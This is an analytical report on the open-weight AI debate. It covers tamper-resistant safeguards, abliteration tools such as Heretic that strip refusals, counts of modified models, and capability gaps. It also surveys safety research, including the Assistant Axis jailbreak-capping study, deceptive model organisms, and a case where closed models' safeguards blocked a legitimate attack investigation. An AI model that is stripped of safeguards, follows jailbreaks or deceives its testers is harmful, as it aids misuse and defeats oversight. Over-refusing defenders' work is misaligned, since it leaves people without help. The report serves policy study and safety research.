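The re-tests of TAR and RMU suggest that both sides are partly right about safeguards, because "easier to develop" can mean easier to study or easier to get right. Public weights made these safeguards easier to study, and outsiders used the weights to find flaws that the designers had missed. But public weights also make a safeguard much harder to get right, since it has to survive anything an attacker can do to the model. The signatories describe how easily people can work on safeguards, while Amodei's points about guardrails and monitoring concern how well the safeguards hold up.

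### Later replies

About a day after Amodei's post, the programmer antirez replied that open models are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, and adds that one person with access could leak a closed model. He argues that open models come out only after testing and after similarly capable models have been available as services for some time. This is partly true of K3. Government institutes tested it before the weights came out, but they reported on July 23 that its safeguards allowed attacks, and Moonshot published the weights four days later.

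He also argues that filtering training data can protect open models in biology, because nobody can fit a whole missing field of science into a prompt. His argument fairly answers the *Deep Ignorance* finding that filtered models use dangerous text when given it, since that experiment supplied only short summaries. But K3 accepts million-token prompts, roughly the length of several books, so the protection may be weaker than he suggests.

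On July 31 Thinking Machines, which had just released its own open-weight model, took a position between the two sides. It agreed that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, and that wider access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. It proposed releasing models in stages. A developer could start with a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports doing so. The company added that the stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. If staged access works, much research on safeguards could happen before a developer publishes the weights.

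The best evidence for the letter's claim about defenders came from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. According to CBS News, its staff tried to investigate the attack with closed models, but the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. This benefit of open weights belongs under B, the other benefits of release. It came partly from weak safeguards, so successfully protecting refusals might have removed it.

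In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An experiment in October supports Papadatos. Researchers at Epoch AI, whose page *Open-weight models* lists the study, used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

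### Altered models already in circulation

People were altering open models in large numbers well before K3. A common method, abliteration, edits out a model's refusal signal, like the attack that Kuo and colleagues tried on SEAM and TAR. In May 2026, Financial Times reporters used a free tool called Heretic to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Later that month, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by WXXI News, gave a count of abliterated models on Hugging Face.

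| Date | What the figure covers | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Models on Hugging Face that people fine-tuned to lack safeguards | About 7,000 | Casper |
| May 2026 | Models that people made with Heretic, by its creator's count | More than 3,500 | The Irish Times |
| May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 | WXXI News |
| Later in 2026 | Hugging Face search results for "abliterated" | More than 8,000 | CBS News |

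These figures measure different things and probably overlap, so they can't be added together or read as one rising series. The clearest trend is the tenfold rise in abliterated models that NPR reported, from about 600 in 2024. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says people have downloaded models made with his tool 13 million times. Downloads don't show how many people use these models, or how many of those people are criminals. Security researchers and the police have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse.

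Abliteration can't restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. But Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice when somebody is using it for harm.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually estimate how far open models lag by finding a closed model with similar test scores and comparing the release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes similar comparisons of general ability.

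| Published | What the researchers compared | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure is based on different tests and a newer open model, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again.

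The true gap could be larger or smaller than these estimates. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten and puts the gap at about six months. He expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious incident, and sees no need to campaign for a ban now. He admits this approach might fail for biological attacks, which are so rare that AI could become far more dangerous before anyone tries one.

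### Needed research and the next release

K3 and the thousands of altered models stay public whether or not an American company publishes a model about as capable as K3, so research on tamper resistance is needed either way.

That research comes too late for K3, but it can help with later models if Moonshot and other publishers adopt the defences. They can do that whether or not the American company publishes anything.

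So the need for research does not by itself give the company a reason to publish. Researchers already have K3, GLM-5.2, gpt-oss and many smaller models to work on. What counts in favour of another release is only the research that it would add. Let s₀ be the harm that research prevents using the models already public, s₁ the harm it would prevent if researchers had the new model too, h the harm that the new model adds, and b its other benefits. The release is then worth

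b + (s₁ − s₀) − h.

In a hypothetical example, research on existing models prevents 3 units of harm. Releasing a new model would raise this to 3.2 but also add 1 unit of harm. The release gets credit for 0.2, so its other benefits have to be worth more than 0.8 to justify it. A developer that claimed all 3.2 would be taking credit for 3 units that researchers could have prevented without its model.

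Developers of open models often defend a release by pointing out that similar models are already public, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling. This is a reasonable argument that h is small. But if the model is similar to existing ones, researchers also learn less from it, so s₁ − s₀ is probably small too. The only exception is a model that differs from the others in a way that helps researchers more than attackers, perhaps a smaller model published with its training data.

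### Whether results on weaker models carry over

Supporters of release can answer that existing public models may be too weak for the research. If safeguards work differently in more capable models, tests on weaker ones could mislead everyone, including closed developers, and researchers would need open weights close to the frontier.

There is some evidence that a model's size affects how well safeguards work. Maiwald and colleagues found that the size of protein models affected both how much filtering achieved and how fast the effort needed to undo it grew. But Hossain and colleagues, in preliminary runs, found larger language models about as easy to tamper with as small ones. No published study seems to have tested directly whether safeguard results from small language models hold for one as large as K3.

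This is a good argument for studying strong models, but K3 has already met much of the need for them. Researchers can work on systems about as capable as the frontier was earlier in the same year, because open models are only months behind closed ones. The argument justifies a further release mainly when the new model is stronger than any public one, and such a model is also likely to add the most harm. In the example, a stronger model might raise the harm prevented from 3 to 5 units but add 8 units of harm, so its other benefits would have to exceed 6 units.

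K3's size also limits who can do this research. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, put its download at 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Companies and researchers can use it internally without paying Moonshot, but few universities have that much hardware available. The "broad community" in the open letter will probably do most of its work on smaller models, or on large ones that others host. Hosted access has limits. According to AISI, some kinds of safety research, including part of its own, require the weights.

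### Whether others will go on publishing

All of this assumes that other developers keep publishing strong models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that the United States had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October 2026. In November the United States tightened the rules on remote access to American chips, which could make such models harder to train, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

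The larger change may come from Beijing, which proposed export controls on advanced AI on October 16. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft could cover models with two trillion weights or more, which would include K3. The ministries took comments until November 15. They also required companies to register such exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), though what counts as exporting a model is less clear.

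If the final rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing their largest models, researchers would have fewer strong models to study, so an American release would add more to their work. The same would be true for American researchers if Washington banned Chinese models. According to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), such a ban would put them at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere kept using the models. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing, an American developer could no longer say that attackers would get a similar model anyway, and its release would add more harm as well as more research.

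## What safety researchers use open weights for

Whether safety research that uses open weights "mainly" addresses risks created by open release depends on how much of it concerns tampering. The previous sections can't show that proportion because they looked specifically at tampering research, where the objection applies. Nobody appears to have published a count, though several teams have counted something close to it.

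### What researchers do with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied how scientists use open-weight models. They searched for papers that named one of eight model families in the title or abstract, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama-3 (2024). They reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers on each family, about 550 in all, and found 258 in which researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. They left out papers that only sent prompts to an open model, since people can do that with a closed one.

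| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining a model's internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing a model so that it needs less computing | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Further pretraining on large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

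The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. For comparison, the team found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and in all of them the researchers only prompted the model. A separate search found 8 papers that fine-tuned a closed model.

This is good evidence that open weights make more kinds of research possible, but it includes no figure for safety research. Miller and colleagues recorded what researchers did to a model, not why. They would put fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests in the same category as fine-tuning it on chemistry questions, and most of their fine-tuning examples are of the second kind.

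Some of their other examples concern safety but have little to do with tampering. Researchers in Singapore looked for the layers of two open models that matter most for safety, then edited those layers to make the models resist jailbreaks. Another team designed images that let an attacker control a model's output more than 80% of the time. Both teams needed the weights, but users can also attack closed models with prompts and images, so both projects address risks that would exist without open release.

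*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, reaches a similar result about methods. The researchers used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers at two conferences. Most findings came from comparing measurements without changing anything inside a model. Studies that did change something inside a model and record the effect mostly used open models. But the catalogue covers AI research in general, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) sorts papers by academic field, so neither separates out safety research.

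### What safety papers are about

The most useful count by subject is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on LessWrong. Its researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers and gave each one a subject. These were the largest subjects:

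| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Robustness to deliberately misleading inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Helping people supervise capable models | 164 | 7% |

None of the 17 subjects is specific to tampering. Many papers on tamper resistance probably fall under safeguards, but the model may have put others under robustness, red-teaming or training. The share of papers on tampering could therefore be above or below 9%. Interpretability alone has more than three times as many papers as safeguards, so tampering is unlikely to dominate safety research as a whole. But the objection concerns only research that open weights make possible, and the count does not record which models the researchers used.

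It also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

The trend is more favourable to the critics. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The combined share for robustness, defence, threat modelling and the control of dangerous abilities rose from 18% to 60%. These subjects would include most research on tampering, but also research on jailbreaks and other attacks that closed models face.

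The early figures are also uncertain. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted only 26 safety papers in 2020, so a few classification decisions could change the shares a lot. In its data, robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) groups safety papers by who wrote them, with 438 from universities and 255 from companies, but not by which model they used. Someone could fill this gap by checking whether each of the 2,328 conference papers needed a model's weights, as Miller and colleagues did with their sample. Both teams have published their data.

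### The sixteen open problems

The survey by Casper and colleagues lists 16 open technical problems. Ten come under headings about tampering: three on training data, three on tamper-resistant training and unlearning, and four on tampering tests. The other six concern staged release and tracing copies of models. But this list is not a count of safety research on open models, so it doesn't show that most or all of that research deals with the consequences of release.

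Casper and colleagues' survey covers only safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models. It leaves out ordinary safety training, content filters and tests that only use prompts, so counting the problems it lists can't show what safety researchers do with open weights.

The list also doesn't show how much research each problem has received. The survey describes research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited and says that companies have little incentive to do it. Although this is a judgment about what the field needs rather than a measurement of its size, it suggests that such research doesn't make up most of the work.

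### Interpretability: the Assistant Axis

Much of the work unrelated to tampering is interpretability research. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated why chatbots sometimes stop behaving like helpful assistants. Several of them work at Anthropic, but they experimented on Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which are open-weight models with between 27 and 70 billion weights.

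Researchers had each of three models play up to 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or an oracle, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. For every character, they averaged the model's internal activity into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors differed most along one line, with fantastical figures such as ghosts and bards at one end and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. Each model's ordinary manner was close to the consultant and reviewer end. The line was very similar in all three models.

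The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as

v = average activity when answering normally − average activity when playing characters.

The researchers had other AI systems play users in long conversations to see how models move along this axis. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about programming or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the nature of AI philosophically. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question next, though the correlation was moderate. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

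The proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activity must be:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, h·v measures how far that activity lies towards the assistant end, and τ is the minimum value allowed for h·v. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises h·v to 5. If h·v is 7, h stays the same.

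Lu and colleagues tried capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. They chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new ones.

People also have emotional conversations with closed chatbots and try the same jailbreaks on them, so this research would be needed in all three closed worlds. Capping would protect closed models better than open ones, because a company can apply it to every reply its service gives, while someone who downloads the weights can leave it out. In the first section's accounting, the benefit to closed services falls outside M and counts in full.

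The study also depended on Google and Meta publishing the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from before the models were trained as assistants. When the researchers pushed these early versions along the axis, the models more often described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The assistant character therefore seems to build on human roles that the models had already learned from ordinary text.

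### Deception and hidden goals

Researchers also study whether a model could deceive its testers or pursue hidden goals. They often train a model, called a model organism, to misbehave in a known way, then check whether their methods detect the misbehavior. The password-locked models described earlier, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built from open models, worked in much the same way. Outside researchers also rely on open weights to study what happens inside models that show emergent misalignment.

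A closed model could deceive its developer as easily as an open one, so research on deception also addresses a risk that would exist without open release. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 34 papers on scheming and deception and 5 on model organisms at the big conferences, together less than 2% of the safety papers there. Their share of all safety research is probably higher, since more of this work may appear on forums and as preprints.

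### Papers, money and value

Even a complete count of papers wouldn't settle what open-weight safety research is mainly about, because papers differ in cost and importance. Some tampering research is expensive. The *Deep Ignorance* team trained several models from scratch, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were meant to match an attacker with a million dollars or more, whereas Lu's team worked with finished models. Tampering could therefore account for a larger share of the spending than of the papers, but nobody seems to have added up the costs. The conference count records the funders named in papers' acknowledgements, including the foundation Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, but not how much each project received.

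The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Papers | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 5 (25%) | $1.2 million (60%) | 3 units (30%) |
| Interpretability | 12 (60%) | $0.6 million (30%) | 2 units (20%) |
| Deception | 3 (15%) | $0.2 million (10%) | 5 units (50%) |

In this example, the research is mainly about interpretability when measured by number of papers, tampering when measured by cost, and deception when measured by value. A critic and a supporter of open release could both describe it accurately using different measures and seem to contradict each other.

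The value of the research matters most for the decision to release a model, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Greenblatt's case for open weights rests on this value, since a few good papers on deception might do more to keep AI under human control than hundreds on other subjects, though they might also achieve nothing.

### Whether closed developers could do the work

A critic could argue that this research doesn't depend on open release. Closed developers can do interpretability research on their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They could also let outsiders study closed models under supervision. Miller and colleagues agree that developers could in theory give researchers much more control over closed models and a better view of their internals.

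Developers may limit access to their models because more access could expose trade secrets and help competitors. Researchers who rely on a company's service depend on its decisions. During the CSET study, OpenAI halved the amount of data that customers could upload for fine-tuning. When a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat earlier experiments on it.

Supervised access might also leave out many of the people who now do safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, companies and funders. It found links for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. It probably missed some links, but most of the growth has come from people outside these groups, who may be the last to get access to a company's model.

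The critic has a better argument about the next release, because much of this research doesn't need the newest models. Of the 258 uses of open weights that Miller and colleagues recorded, 49 involved GPT-2, which was already five years old when their sample ended, and most of the other models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. Lu's team used no model with more than 70 billion weights. As with research on tampering, the models already public weaken the case for publishing a new one.

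Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. To allow the same research without publishing its weights, a closed developer would have to let outsiders read and change the model's activations at any layer. For a study like Lu's, it would also have to provide the version from before assistant training and keep both versions available long enough for others to repeat the experiments.
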